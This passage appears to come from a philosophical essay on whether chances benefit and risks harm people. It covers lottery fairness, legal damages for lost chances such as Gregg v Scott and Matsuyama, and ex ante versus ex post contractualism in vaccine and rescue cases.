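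A fair draw may still not benefit the loser. Bob may reject the $2 from a biased draw because the draw wronged him, but accept it from a fair one because he has nothing to protest. In that case, the fair odds removed a complaint without making him better off. He also couldn't ask for another draw. If he could have, he might have done so as eagerly as Ben would.

Acceptance also depends on what people could get by refusing. In the experiment reported in *Parity Promotes Peace*, players could settle a conflict with a fair coin toss. The option reduced conflict, more so when the players were closer in strength, but some conflict remained. A strong player has less reason to agree to even odds, because fighting may offer better ones. Their refusal wouldn't show that the toss was unfair. A weak player might accept even a biased toss because it is better than a fight.

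Sugden and Wang note plenty of evidence that people judge unequal results differently depending on the procedure behind them, but they think the research covers too narrow a range of procedures. The stakes matter too. The families in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment could win $10, and people who accept a small loss because the draw was fair may feel quite differently about being denied a kidney transplant or a school place, or being drafted into the military.

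Even when the stakes are high, acceptance depends on what losers believe about the draw. Bob would accept a rigged toss as readily as an honest one if nobody found out it was rigged. If the toss was honest and he spends the whole night begging for another, his begging doesn't show that anything was wrong with it, because almost anyone who was going to die would beg.

A hospital still has good reason to care whether patients accept its draws. If two procedures are equally fair, it should prefer the one that causes less bitterness. Complaints can also lead people to check the procedure for faults, as happened after the 1969 draft lottery.

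## A chance of safety or a risk of harm

A 90% chance of surviving is also a 10% risk of dying. Suppose one in ten people who undergo a certain operation die of it, and the rest go home healthy. Bob has a disease that will certainly kill him without the operation. Carla is healthy, but the hospital mixes up its records and operates on her by mistake. Let survival again be worth 100 and death 0:

| | Expected value without the operation | Expected value with it | Change |
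|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0 | 90 | +90 |
| Carla | 100 | 90 | −10 |

If both die, the surgeon can truthfully tell each family that their relative had a 90% chance of surviving. Bob's family may be grateful that somebody tried, but Carla's family will be appalled, because she was safe until the hospital put her in danger.

In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry defends the claim that one person can gain and another lose even when both end up in the same position, which some philosophers find odd. Suppose someone eases one patient's severe schizophrenia while someone else worsens another patient's mild schizophrenia, until the two are equally ill. Perry sees nothing strange in saying that the first patient benefited and the second was harmed.

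The baseline with which we compare a person's chance is not always so clear. Suppose Bob's surgeon was careless, and a careful one would have given him a 95% chance. Bob's chance was 90 percentage points higher than it would have been with no operation, but 5 points lower than with the operation his surgeon owed him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that a doctor who improves a patient's condition less than she should has harmed him. Perry thinks she has only failed to benefit him enough, because harm requires making someone worse off than before.

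The same is true of the kidney. If the hospital had already promised it to Bob, the toss halved his chance instead of raising it from zero. When the doctor tells Bob's sister that "he had a good chance", it means little to her unless she also knows what his chance would have been without the toss.

### Whether people who escape were harmed too

If a chance of a good is itself a good, as Saunders argues, then a risk of harm ought to be a harm. Imagine 1,000 people live near the plant with the dangerous fumes, and the fumes make one of them ill. Most people would say the company harmed that person. If risks are harms, it harmed all 1,000, including the 999 who don't get ill.

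The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein accepts this. *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) starts from Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest, and Finkelstein argues that we have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, we want chances of benefit and don't want risks of harm. Satisfying a preference benefits us and thwarting it harms us, so a risk harms us even if nothing comes of it. According to an essay in the student law journal *Lex Loci* (2013), Finkelstein also accepts the corollary that a "chance benefit" is good for us whatever happens, which would mean that Bob's toss did him some good.

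The debate is mostly about pure risks, where the threatened harm never occurs and the people at risk never find out. This excludes the effects of knowing about a risk, such as fear, sleepless nights and the cost of new locks. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. The gun does not fire, and she never does it again. Bowen assumes that what she did matters morally, but denies that it harmed the housemate.

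Bowen objects that we usually want to avoid risks only because we want to avoid what they might lead to. Suppose a man wants it to snow so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never gets to the slopes, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good. In the same way, the housemate wants not to be at risk because she wants not to be shot, and nobody shot her. Henning made much the same point using can openers as an example.

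Someone might also dislike risk for its own sake, just as Stefánsson and Bradley's climber likes it. Bowen allows that a risk might harm such a person. But then the roulette player would harm only housemates who have this unusual dislike, even though what she does is serious no matter who is asleep in the bed. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends an account like Finkelstein's but acknowledges that it is widely unpopular.

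Bowen's other main objection concerns people whom the risk does catch up with. Suppose someone exposes one victim to a 50% risk of an electric shock and another to a 25% risk of the same shock, which does 100 points of harm. If the harm of a risk is proportional to its probability, we get these figures:

| | Victim at 50% risk | Victim at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the victim escapes | 50 | 25 |
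| Harm if the shock comes and we add the two harms | 150 | 125 |
| Harm if the shock comes and absorbs the harm of the risk | 100 | 100 |
| What the shock adds if it absorbs the harm of the risk | 50 | 75 |

The second row is hard to believe, since two people who suffer the same shock seem equally badly off. Finkelstein avoids this result by holding that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk. But then the same shock makes one victim worse off by 50 and the other by 75, and Bowen finds no good explanation for the difference.

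Chance benefits face the same difficulty. Suppose a chance is worth 50 to Bob if he loses, but a kidney absorbs this value if he wins. Winning would make him only 50 points better off than losing, while a patient with a 25% chance would be 75 points better off. But the kidney would save either patient's life, and saving a life isn't worth less because the patient had better odds.

### Interests, options and dignity

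Perry's case against Finkelstein depends on ranking interests. We have core interests in things like life, health and freedom of movement. Because I have an interest in you not injuring me, I also have an interest in you not trying to injure me and not putting me at risk of injury. These further interests are second-order because they exist only to protect the first. Perry thinks only setbacks to core interests are harms.

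A second-order interest can still support a right. Perry thinks I can have a right that you not try to injure me, even if a failed attempt does me no harm, because people who respect this right will injure me less often. This explains how the roulette player can wrong her housemate without making her worse off. Perry offers the distinction tentatively and admits relying on strong intuition, but the distinction fits our ordinary reasons for caring about risk better than Finkelstein's view does.

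The philosopher John Oberdiek looks for a core interest that a risk does set back. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of one of his articles, notes that his theory must explain why imposing a risk is wrong without relying on any distress it causes. Oberdiek argues that risks reduce our autonomy, because we need enough acceptable options to lead a life of our own and risks close some of them off. If someone lays a trap on a path, walking that way is no longer a safe option for you, even if you never meant to go there. If a bullet flies just past your head, you are for a moment not free to move safely, because a step to the left would have killed you.

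In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) finds this an odd account of what is wrong with shooting at people. The victim of an attempted murder is unlikely to complain about losing the option of stepping left. A person in a coma has no such option to lose, yet shooting at them is just as bad. Bowen adds babies and the sleeping housemate as further examples.

Another problem is that the trap closes off the path because anyone who steps there will certainly get hurt. The only uncertainty is whether someone will go that way. A one in a thousand risk from fumes, by contrast, leaves a resident able to do nearly everything they could do before. Oberdiek has identified something people can lose without being injured, but how much they lose does not closely track the odds of harm.

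If risks harm us by closing options, as Oberdiek holds, chances should benefit us by opening them. An invitation to an audition does this, because the actor can then prepare, turn up and perform. But Bob can only lie in bed while someone else tosses the coin, so Oberdiek's account gives little support to the idea that the toss benefited him.

Placani proposes that some risks set back an interest in dignity. People who aim to harm you treat you as a mere target, and Placani thinks this leaves you worse off even if they miss. Perry had assumed, for the sake of argument, that a risk sets back no core interest, and Placani objects that this assumes the conclusion. The objection is not quite fair, because Perry mentioned indignity and set it aside to consider the risk alone. Placani's argument also covers only risks that people impose to cause harm, so it would apply to a gunman but doesn't show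 that the company running the plant harmed the residents who stayed well.

### When the risk would do its harm

Rowe argues that a risk alone can't affect a person's interests. In an example from *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), Beth loads a six-shooter with one bullet, which she reasonably believes is live but is in fact a blank. She aims at Adam and pulls the trigger, and he notices nothing. Beth thinks there is a one in six chance of killing him, but that probability exists only in her mind, and Rowe denies that anything there can set back Adam's interests. Her act is still an affront to his dignity. This counts against Placani too, because the affront doesn't depend on any objective chance of harm.

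Rowe discusses objective chances using a case called Deadly Bingo. Beth points a gun at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that the gun fires if number 13 comes out. Suppose a different ball comes out. If the risk harmed Adam, it must have done so while the balls were tumbling, because there was no risk before Beth switched on the machine and the matter was settled once a ball came out. But suppose a perfect predictor already knows, while the balls are tumbling, that number 13 will stay in. Someone looking after Adam's interests who learned this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so Rowe concludes that the risk was not bad for Adam.

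Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that the predictor changes the case, because an objective chance is the best judgement anyone could make beforehand. If perfect prediction is possible, the chance of number 13 was zero all along, so Adam was never at risk and we can learn nothing about risks from the example. If perfect prediction is impossible, his guardian would have good reason to pay. Stefánsson compares a risk to the temperature outside, which can make it unsafe for Beth to go running whether or not she knows the temperature.

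This is a good answer to Rowe's question about timing, but it doesn't show that the risk was itself a harm. The guardian's willingness to pay while the balls are tumbling is just what Chance Instrumentalism would predict, since Adam might be about to die. For the example to show that the risk was itself a harm, the guardian would have to regard Adam as worse off even after the machine had stopped. Suppose the guardian could then choose between leaving Adam with a past risk that came to nothing and giving him a mild headache in exchange for never having been at risk. It is hard to believe anyone who cared about Adam would choose the headache.

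### Denying that risks harm while affirming that chances benefit

It is difficult to hold both that Bob's toss did him some good and that the fumes did nothing to the residents who stayed well, though many people will want to. If a 50% chance makes Bob better off whatever happens, then someone who cancels the toss takes that benefit away, which looks like a harm. But the hospital also took away some of Carla's chance of survival when it operated on her by mistake, since a risk of dying is just a reduced chance of living. So if chances are goods, she lost some of a good even if she recovered completely.

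One might answer that harms and benefits are not morally symmetrical. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) argues that preventing and relieving harms seems to matter more morally than providing comparable or even greater benefits. But this makes it harder to take chances seriously while dismissing risks, because someone persuaded by Shiffrin's argument would sooner dismiss the chances.

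Bradley's idea that chances have diminishing value doesn't help much either. It implies that Carla loses less value from a drop of ten percentage points than a dying patient would gain from a rise of ten, but she still loses some.

The two views are compatible if a chance is good because it is fair. Someone can think that the toss treated Bob equally without thinking that it improved his life, and so can deny that a risk makes anyone's life worse. Rowe can say this, even though he and Hersch call chances a "secondary good". Stefánsson is also consistent, since he thinks that chances benefit people and that risks harm them.

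### What courts pay for a lost chance

Courts sometimes have to value a chance in money. The English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911) concerned a contest that offered theatrical engagements to twelve of fifty finalists. Miss Chaplin was a finalist, but the organiser failed to give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the final selection. Nobody could show that she would have won, but the jury awarded her £100 and the Court of Appeal upheld the award.

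In a passage quoted in *Causation*, Get Revising's notes for law students, the judge Fletcher Moulton reasoned that the essence of the contract was "that she was to be given a chance". If all finalists had equal odds, hers were 24%. Perry, who counts losing the option of entering a contest as a harm in itself, would also say that the organiser harmed her. But the court valued her chance as it stood before the selection. If she had attended and not been selected, the organiser would have kept his promise and owed her nothing.

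English courts later did the same for a woman whose lawyer missed a deadline, so she never got to bring her case. They worked out the most she could have won and reduced it for the chance that she would have lost. They have been much less willing to compensate patients in this way.

In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a boy injured his hip in a fall, the hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% probability that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him £11,500, a quarter of full damages. The House of Lords overturned the award. Because the fall had more probably than not already done the damage, the Lords treated it as having done so, which meant the delay had made no difference. In effect, they took the 25% to be doubt about what had already happened inside his hip, rather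 than a chance he still had when he reached the hospital. Under the decision, no damages are due for a mere possibility that treatment would have worked.

In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), also in the House of Lords, a doctor's negligence delayed Mr Gregg's cancer treatment. He had started with a 45% chance of avoiding the deterioration that later occurred, and the trial judge found that the delay had reduced that chance by 20 percentage points. The judge dismissed the claim because of *Hotson*, and the Lords upheld his decision by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, argued that losing a 45% prospect of recovery is "just as much a real loss" as losing a 55% one (quoted on an Oxford University Press textbook page).

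Under the usual rule, a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery can prove that the doctor probably caused the outcome and receives full damages, while a patient who loses a 45% chance receives nothing. The rule is blunt because it compensates for the outcome, in full or not at all, and never for the lost chance. The majority in *Gregg* held that worse odds alone did not count as an injury that a patient could sue for, which is close to Perry's view, while Lord Nicholls was closer to Finkelstein's.

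In *Matsuyama v Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts jury found that a doctor's negligence had deprived a man with stomach cancer of a 37.5% chance of survival. Full damages for his death would have been $875,000, so the award for the lost chance was 37.5% of that, or $328,125. The state's highest court upheld the award, treating the lost chance as the injury.

The usual formula is:

Damages = full damages × (chance before the negligence − chance after it)

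*Lost chance causation* (2018), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 45% to 15%, with full damages of $600,000. The formula multiplies full damages by the drop in the chance of recovery, which gives $600,000 × (0.45 − 0.15) = $180,000.

The $180,000 award can also be read as compensation for the deaths the negligence caused, rather than for the loss of a 30% chance in its own right. Of 100 such patients, 15 recover and 85 die. If the negligence saved nobody, 55 of those 85 would have died anyway and 30 died because of the negligence, but nobody can tell which deaths are which. The doctors have caused 30 deaths, so they ought to pay 30 × $600,000 = $18 million. But if the 85 bereaved families receive $180,000 each, the doctors pay only $15.3 million.

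The missing $2.7 million equals $180,000 for each of the 15 patients who recovered. So the formula gives the right total only if those patients can claim too, as they could if losing a chance were itself the injury. *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, a law article, proposes dividing the added risk of death by the total risk instead. Each family then gets 30/85 of full damages, or about $211,800, which comes to $18 million for the 85 families. Under this method, the odds are evidence of how likely the doctor is to have caused a death, and the chance has no separate value.

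The article warns that treating the lost chance as the injury could make people liable whenever they carelessly put others in danger, even if nothing happens. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, welcome that result and would let people sue over unreasonable risks alone. (This is not the Perry who denies that risks are harms.) *Unrealized Torts* (2002) opposes it, arguing that negligence law gives us duties not to injure people but no separate duty to avoid creating risks of injury.

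Courts also compensate people for lost chances for reasons unrelated to what a chance is worth. If a patient already has a 60% risk of dying from a disease, the family can't prove that negligence probably caused the death. According to a review on Jotwell, most American courts award partial damages in such cases for deterrence and fairness, since otherwise doctors could neglect their sickest patients without ever having to pay.

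All these claimants also differ from Bob in that they complained that someone had wrongly deprived them of a chance, whereas Bob had his. If the doctor had rigged the toss against him, he would be in Miss Chaplin's position, and a court that followed *Matsuyama* might award his family half of full damages. After an honest toss, his family would receive nothing because the doctor did nothing wrong, so the lack of an award doesn't show whether the chance left Bob with anything of value.

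A better test is whether courts give a wrongdoer credit for a chance that the victim had and lost. Suppose two careless drivers each kill a pedestrian. The first driver's victim had a 90% chance of getting out of the way, and the second's had a 10% chance. If a chance were a lasting benefit, the first driver could ask the court to deduct its value from the damages. No court would agree to that, since the families have suffered the same loss and a victim's good odds of survival do not reduce ordinary damages for a death.

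## Whether good odds beforehand weaken a victim's complaint

A driver who kills someone through carelessness can't defend himself by saying the death was unlikely, because he should have been driving carefully. But officials who run a vaccination programme may take every care and choose what is best for each child on the evidence they have, while knowing that some children will die anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether this weakens the complaint of the children who die. Much of the debate takes place within contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon.

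Scanlon asks whether we could justify an act to every person it affects. An act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. People can object only on their own behalf, and we compare their complaints one against another instead of adding them up. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so we should rescue him even if millions are watching.

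Weighing complaints is simple when we know what will happen to everyone. When we know only the risks, contractualists have to decide how strong each complaint is. Ex ante contractualists discount a complaint by how unlikely the harm was beforehand, so a one in a thousand risk of death supports a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Ex post contractualists count the full complaint of whoever ends up harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that will be. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting Johann Frick.

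### A million children

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's best-known cases, in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine, and it can produce only one. Rüger adds the hidden-gene vaccine to these cases. None of the vaccines kills anyone, but children die from the virus when a vaccine fails to protect them.

| | What happens | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
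|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | All the children die | Certain death | Death |
| Leg vaccine | All live, each with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| Random vaccine | It fails each child with a probability of 1 in 1,000 | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| Known-gene vaccine | It fails 1,000 children whose names we know | Certain death | Death |
| Hidden-gene vaccine | It fails 1,000 children, but a computer fault has wiped their names | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |

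Each of the million children who get the random vaccine faces at most a 0.1% risk of death, but some deaths are almost certain. The risks are independent, so the chance that all the children survive is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. On average, 1,000 children die.

Frick prefers the random vaccine to the leg vaccine, and the leg vaccine to the known-gene vaccine. An ex post contractualist prefers the leg vaccine to both others, because a child who dies loses more than any child left with one good leg. Frick objects that this view treats children whom the random vaccine fails the same as children whom the known-gene vaccine was always going to fail.

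A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's losses, would disagree with both. Suppose full health is worth 100 points, life with a paralysed leg 80 and death 0. With the leg vaccine, the children lose 20 million points in total, while 1,000 deaths are a loss of only 100,000. So a utilitarian would use the known-gene vaccine if it were the only alternative to the leg vaccine.

### One child at a time

Frick's main argument starts with a single child. If Ann were the only patient, the random vaccine would be worth 99.9 to her and the leg vaccine 80, so anyone who cared about her would choose the random one. If there were a second child with the same prospects, what happened to him would have no effect on Ann, so there would still be no reason to choose differently for either of them. The same reasoning applies as more children are added, up to a million. We could then truthfully tell each child that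 we did what was best for them, given what we knew, but we could not say this to any of them if we had chosen the leg vaccine.

An ex post contractualist has to hold that the random vaccine becomes wrong at some point, although no child's prospects have changed. Steuwer shows how odd this is with a case in which every Californian will lose a little finger because of polluted groundwater. A chemical would prevent this, but it carries an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death for each person. Across 40 million residents, the chance that somebody dies is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, it is only about 1%. An ex post contractualist who discounts for the chance that nobody dies might let every county release the chemical but forbid the state to release it everywhere. Steuwer asks whom the state's release would wrong that the counties' releases would not.

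The other main argument for the ex ante view is that modern life is full of small risks. Roads, air travel and building work all kill people, and nobody's convenience matters as much as a life. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) recommends the ex ante view because the alternative makes it hard to justify the risks of most public policy. James adds that the same risk can matter to one decision-maker and not to another. Your risk of killing someone on a drive to the shop may be too small for you to consider, but an authority that sets traffic rules can see what happens over thousands of such trips.

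Contractualists also cannot treat risk as a special topic to deal with later. Fried (2012) points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who aims a gun at your head and pulls the trigger is not certain to hurt you, since the gun might misfire.

Sophia Reibetanz defends a narrower ex post view, on which we count a victim's full complaint only if we know that somebody will be harmed. This permits a risk that may well harm nobody. Steuwer objects that even a tiny chance of harming nobody would then stop us from counting the full complaint. Suppose a coin toss will harm either Ann or Bob, unless the coin lands on its edge and harms neither. It is hard to believe that this remote possibility could make an otherwise forbidden toss permissible. The random vaccine similarly has a 1 in 10⁴³⁴ chance of leaving every child alive.

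### Deciding as if we knew more

The strongest support for the ex post side comes from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them both one of two medicines. Perfect sight is worth 100 to each of them:

| | Adam, if the chance favours him | Bill, if the chance favours Adam | Expected value to each boy |
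|---|---|---|---|
| Safe medicine | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Risky medicine | 100 | 65 | 82.5 |

The risky medicine is equally likely to favour Bill, in which case the boys' results are swapped. A guardian who cared only about one of the boys would choose it for him. But Teresa thinks it more important to help whichever boy ends up worse off, so she would choose the safe medicine if she knew which boy would be unlucky, whether it was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue that she should choose the safe medicine now, since learning which boy it would be wouldn't change her choice.

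On this view, the guardians agree only because they are ignorant. Suppose Teresa knew that the medicine would favour Adam, but Bill's guardian still thought it was an even gamble. Teresa couldn't justify giving it to Bill by saying that his guardian had wanted it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the same is true if she had failed to look up information that was easy to get.

The argument fails when Adam is the only patient. Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the safe one if she knew he would not, so she can't tell in advance what full information would lead her to do. The same is true if the boys will either both be lucky or both be unlucky. This gives ex post contractualists an answer to Frick. They can reply that we have no idea whether we would regret giving the random vaccine to one child, but if we give it to a million, we can be practically certain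 that there will be a child to whom we could not have justified it if we had known the outcome.

The principle, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve state it, applies only if we would make the same choice in every possible case, so practical certainty is not quite enough. It covers the hidden-gene vaccine, which kills exactly 1,000 children whoever they are, but it doesn't strictly cover the random vaccine, which might kill none. Ignoring unlikely cases in general would be a mistake, since most people who buy fire insurance would not have bought it if they had known they would have no fire that year. But the chance that the random vaccine kills no one is 1 in 10⁴³⁴, which is far too small to matter here, even with a million legs at stake.

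The argument also assumes that Teresa is right to favour the boy who ends up worse off. A utilitarian with full information would choose the risky medicine, which gives the boys 165 points between them instead of 160.

### Hiding the victims' names

Rüger's hidden-gene vaccine is a serious problem for Frick. As far as each parent can tell, a child who might carry the gene has a 99.9% chance of full health, as with the random vaccine, so Frick has to allow the hidden-gene vaccine. But he forbids the known-gene vaccine, which fails the same number of children for the same reason. His view therefore seems to imply that letting 1,000 children die so that the others can keep the use of both legs can become permissible just because no one knows any longer which children carry the gene.

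Suppose officials have chosen the hidden-gene vaccine, and then somebody repairs the computer and the names of the thousand children it would fail appear. Another vaccine would fail a different thousand, whose names are still unknown. Rüger thinks switching would be arbitrary, since it would only favour one group over the other. The children on the list would be asking for a second lottery, much as Bob did after he lost the toss for the kidney.

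Rüger also describes a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. One box has thin glass and the others have thick glass. You must let him shoot either at the thin box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 thick ones, where flying glass will disfigure the hostages and leave each with a life worth 95 instead of 100. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualism requires you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where:

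- If he shoots at the thin box, each hostage has an expected value of 25/26 × 100, or about 96.2.
- If he shoots at the thick boxes, each has an expected value of 1/26 × 100 + 25/26 × 95, or about 95.2.

Each hostage should therefore want him to shoot at the thin box, and Frick's view implies that you should let him. With only ten thick boxes, the figures would be 90.9 and 95.5, and you should save the person in the thin one. The answer changes at 20 thick boxes. Frick calls this kind of reasoning "counting the numbers without aggregating", because the number of hostages affects each person's prospects. Rüger replies that adding hostages makes nobody's injury any worse, so making someone's death depend on their number is just what contractualists wanted to avoid.

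Frick does limit when officials can appeal to ignorance. He thinks that if a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive, officials may skip it and tell each child that there are justifiable limits to what they can spend on finding out more. By the same reasoning, they should run a cheap test, and they certainly should not erase the names on purpose. But this doesn't help with Rüger's case, in which nobody can recover the names.

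The trouble may lie in the idea of "each person's prospects". Steuwer adapts a case from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, in which a doctor must give two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, the same treatment. One has disease X and the other disease Y, but the doctor doesn't know which. If she thinks of them as Deborah and Eric, they have identical prospects, and the same treatment seems best for both. If she thinks of them as the patient with X and the patient with Y, she knows that whatever she does will be better for one and worse for the other. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of doing what is best for everyone in expectation is not completely defined. Steuwer thinks the doctor would be deceiving herself if she saw no conflict between the patients' interests.

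### The doomed and the luckless

Steuwer proposes keeping the ex ante view but discounting complaints by objective chance instead of epistemic probability. When the officials choose the hidden-gene vaccine, a child with the gene is already certain to die, so that child has a full complaint even though nobody can say who it is. If the random vaccine's failures are really random, the children it fails are unlucky, since each had an excellent chance of surviving and no fact about them settled beforehand that they would die. Steuwer would therefore allow the random vaccine and reject the hidden-gene vaccine.

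For Steuwer, the test is whether we could justify the choice to the child, and we don't need to know the child's name to apply it. If the doomed child's complaint is strong enough to rule out the vaccine when we know the child is called Leo, it should be strong enough when we know only that the child has the gene. Spiekermann makes a related distinction, based on whether the loser could easily have won.

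Steuwer also appeals to a story about an air base in the Second World War, though the man who told it could not vouch for it. In the story, only one pilot in four survived their missions. A rejected plan would have sent half of them out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed safe. Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if all the pilots boarded planes without knowing which ones carried the extra bombs. The pilots might not agree, since the plan would double their odds of survival. Eyal suggests that people dislike it because the commanders, rather than the enemy, would be killing the pilots. Steuwer replies that it would be equally bad if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders refused to call the planes back.

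The main objection to Steuwer's view is that it can go against what every parent wants. No parent has a reason to prefer the random vaccine to the hidden-gene vaccine, and every parent prefers either to the leg vaccine. Yet if the random vaccine were unavailable, Steuwer's view would favour the leg vaccine, which would paralyse a million legs. The view also makes a vaccine's permissibility depend on whether it fails because of a mutation or a gene, a difference that Frick and Rüger both think is irrelevant. Steuwer can answer that the parents of the doomed children want the hidden-gene vaccine only because they don't know who they are. That seems a good reply on behalf of those children, but the other 999,000 would still be worse off with the leg vaccine.

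### When the numbers are large

Steuwer disagrees with Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve about random risks. In a case from Otsuka, the government can avert a disaster either in a way that destroys a man's leg in Florida or by exposing 40 million Californians to a giant roulette wheel that will kill exactly one of them. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg, but Steuwer would spin the wheel, because if the man lost his leg, nobody could ever name a person with a stronger complaint than his. The wheel would never have been spun, so there would be no fact about whom it would have killed.

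Steuwer's view has the same implication if the wheel kills ten people, which is harder to accept. Another vaccine case gives a reason to accept it. Suppose a disease will give every Californian a limp for two months, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one person in four million. Most people would allow the vaccine, although about ten people will die. But if we don't add complaints together, one man's leg matters more than any number of temporary limps. So if the ten deaths also mattered more than the leg, our ranking would be circular, with the deaths above the leg, the leg above the limps, and the limps above the deaths. Steuwer adds that at some number of deaths we should set contractualism aside, just as many people think we may violate a person's rights to prevent a catastrophe.

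Ex post contractualists have a problem of their own with the way deaths are distributed. Steuwer compares the wheel with two other ways of endangering the same 40 million people:

| | Each person's risk | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel kills exactly one person | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 100% |
| Separate guns each fire at random | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 63% |
| A gas kills everyone or no one | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million |

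The gas is a correlated risk, meaning that it harms either everyone or no one. If ex post contractualists discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anyone dies, they get a strong complaint against the wheel and almost none against the gas. To avoid this, they could add up the 40 million tiny complaints against the gas, but then it is hard to see why the football viewers can't add up theirs against Jones.

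Frick's theory also has trouble when many people are at risk. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on reducing the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 others. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, who faces certain death, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save 20 on average, and Frick admits that his theory goes too far in still favouring the trapped miner. He would therefore add a separate concern for people's overall well-being. Rüger points out that ex post contractualists can do the same. They could say that the random vaccine is hard to justify to the children who die, but that a million paralysed legs would be worse.

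Other contractualists try to count both kinds of complaint. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes weighing the harms people actually suffer together with the risks they have to live under. This counts a victim's death in full while also considering what everyone else would face if we banned a useful activity, but we still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### What a justification gives the victim

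Suppose the officials choose the random vaccine and Leo is one of the children it fails. They tell his parents that it was the best choice for him on the evidence they had. If Frick is right, this justifies the choice to Leo. It doesn't follow that Leo benefited, and Frick himself denies that a chance typically leaves the person harmed any better off. His parents can accept the justification and still point out that Leo is no better off than if the officials had done nothing, since he would have died without a vaccine too, and that the leg vaccine would have saved his life.

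Steuwer offers a justification that doesn't rely on a benefit. Someone killed by the roulette wheel would have had no right to protect herself from a 1 in 40 million risk if that meant another person would lose a leg. So she can't complain that the government, which had no special reason to favour her, didn't protect her in that way.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also distinguish the two matters. They think a chance adds nothing to a person's well-being if the person did not benefit from it, but the fact that the person had a fair chance may still matter. If so, Teresa should compare a result in which both boys get 80 with one in which a boy gets 65 after having had an equal chance of getting 100. She might then choose the risky medicine, but only if fairness mattered enough to outweigh the worse result.

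*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. In Leo's case, paying £100,000 to each of 1,000 bereaved families would cost £100 per vaccinated child. Judged only by each child's prospects beforehand, this is an insurance policy, and parents might reasonably prefer to keep the £100. James treats compensation as a new question about what people can reasonably expect from now on, given what would help to put things right. But if the original choice was fully justified to Leo, there is no earlier wrong to put right, and the case for paying his parents needs another basis.

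### When people really agree

Even if the children would have agreed, nobody asked them. Steuwer gives no weight to agreement that people would have given only because they lacked information. Actual consent, however, can weaken a complaint. Suppose an adult who knows the odds can choose between the leg vaccine and the random vaccine, picks the random one and dies. He has lost as much as Leo, but he can hardly complain that the doctor gave him what he asked for. The same seems true if he chose the hidden-gene vaccine and turned out to have the gene, as long as nobody could have told him beforehand. If the doctor knew and kept quiet, the man's consent would count for very little.

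Where people can choose for themselves, officials can offer both vaccines and may not need to compare complaints. Individual choice is impossible if the government has to treat the water supply or release something into the air, because people who would refuse the risk have to bear it with everyone else. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) objects that some people could reasonably reject the levels of risk that ex ante contractualists allow, and proposes taking a population's average attitude to risk into account. Using the average may be a sensible way to set policy, but it doesn't mean that a cautious person has consented to the risk.

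If Adam and Bill were adults, both would ask Teresa for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for their autonomy would require her to agree, since the medicine is hers and they have no right to decide how she uses it. It would be different if they had hired her to act for them.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this to breast cancer screening. In 2009, a United States task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. Without routine screening, more women would die early. A doctor should advise a patient based on her own prospects and let her decide. But the officials also had a duty to the women who would turn out to have undetected cancer. They might, for example, have had reason to move money from other services into making mammograms more accurate,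 even if this slightly lowered every woman's expected well-being.

Consent also depends on what else a person could have chosen. James notes that Jones, in the transmitter room example, did not take on the risk voluntarily. Either the accident was a freak event that nobody associated with the job, or he had no decent alternative to the job. If Jones had known about the shocks and turned down safer work for higher pay, the viewers might have a better case for watching the rest of the match, though most people would probably still want someone to switch off the current.

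## Whether the loser could really have won

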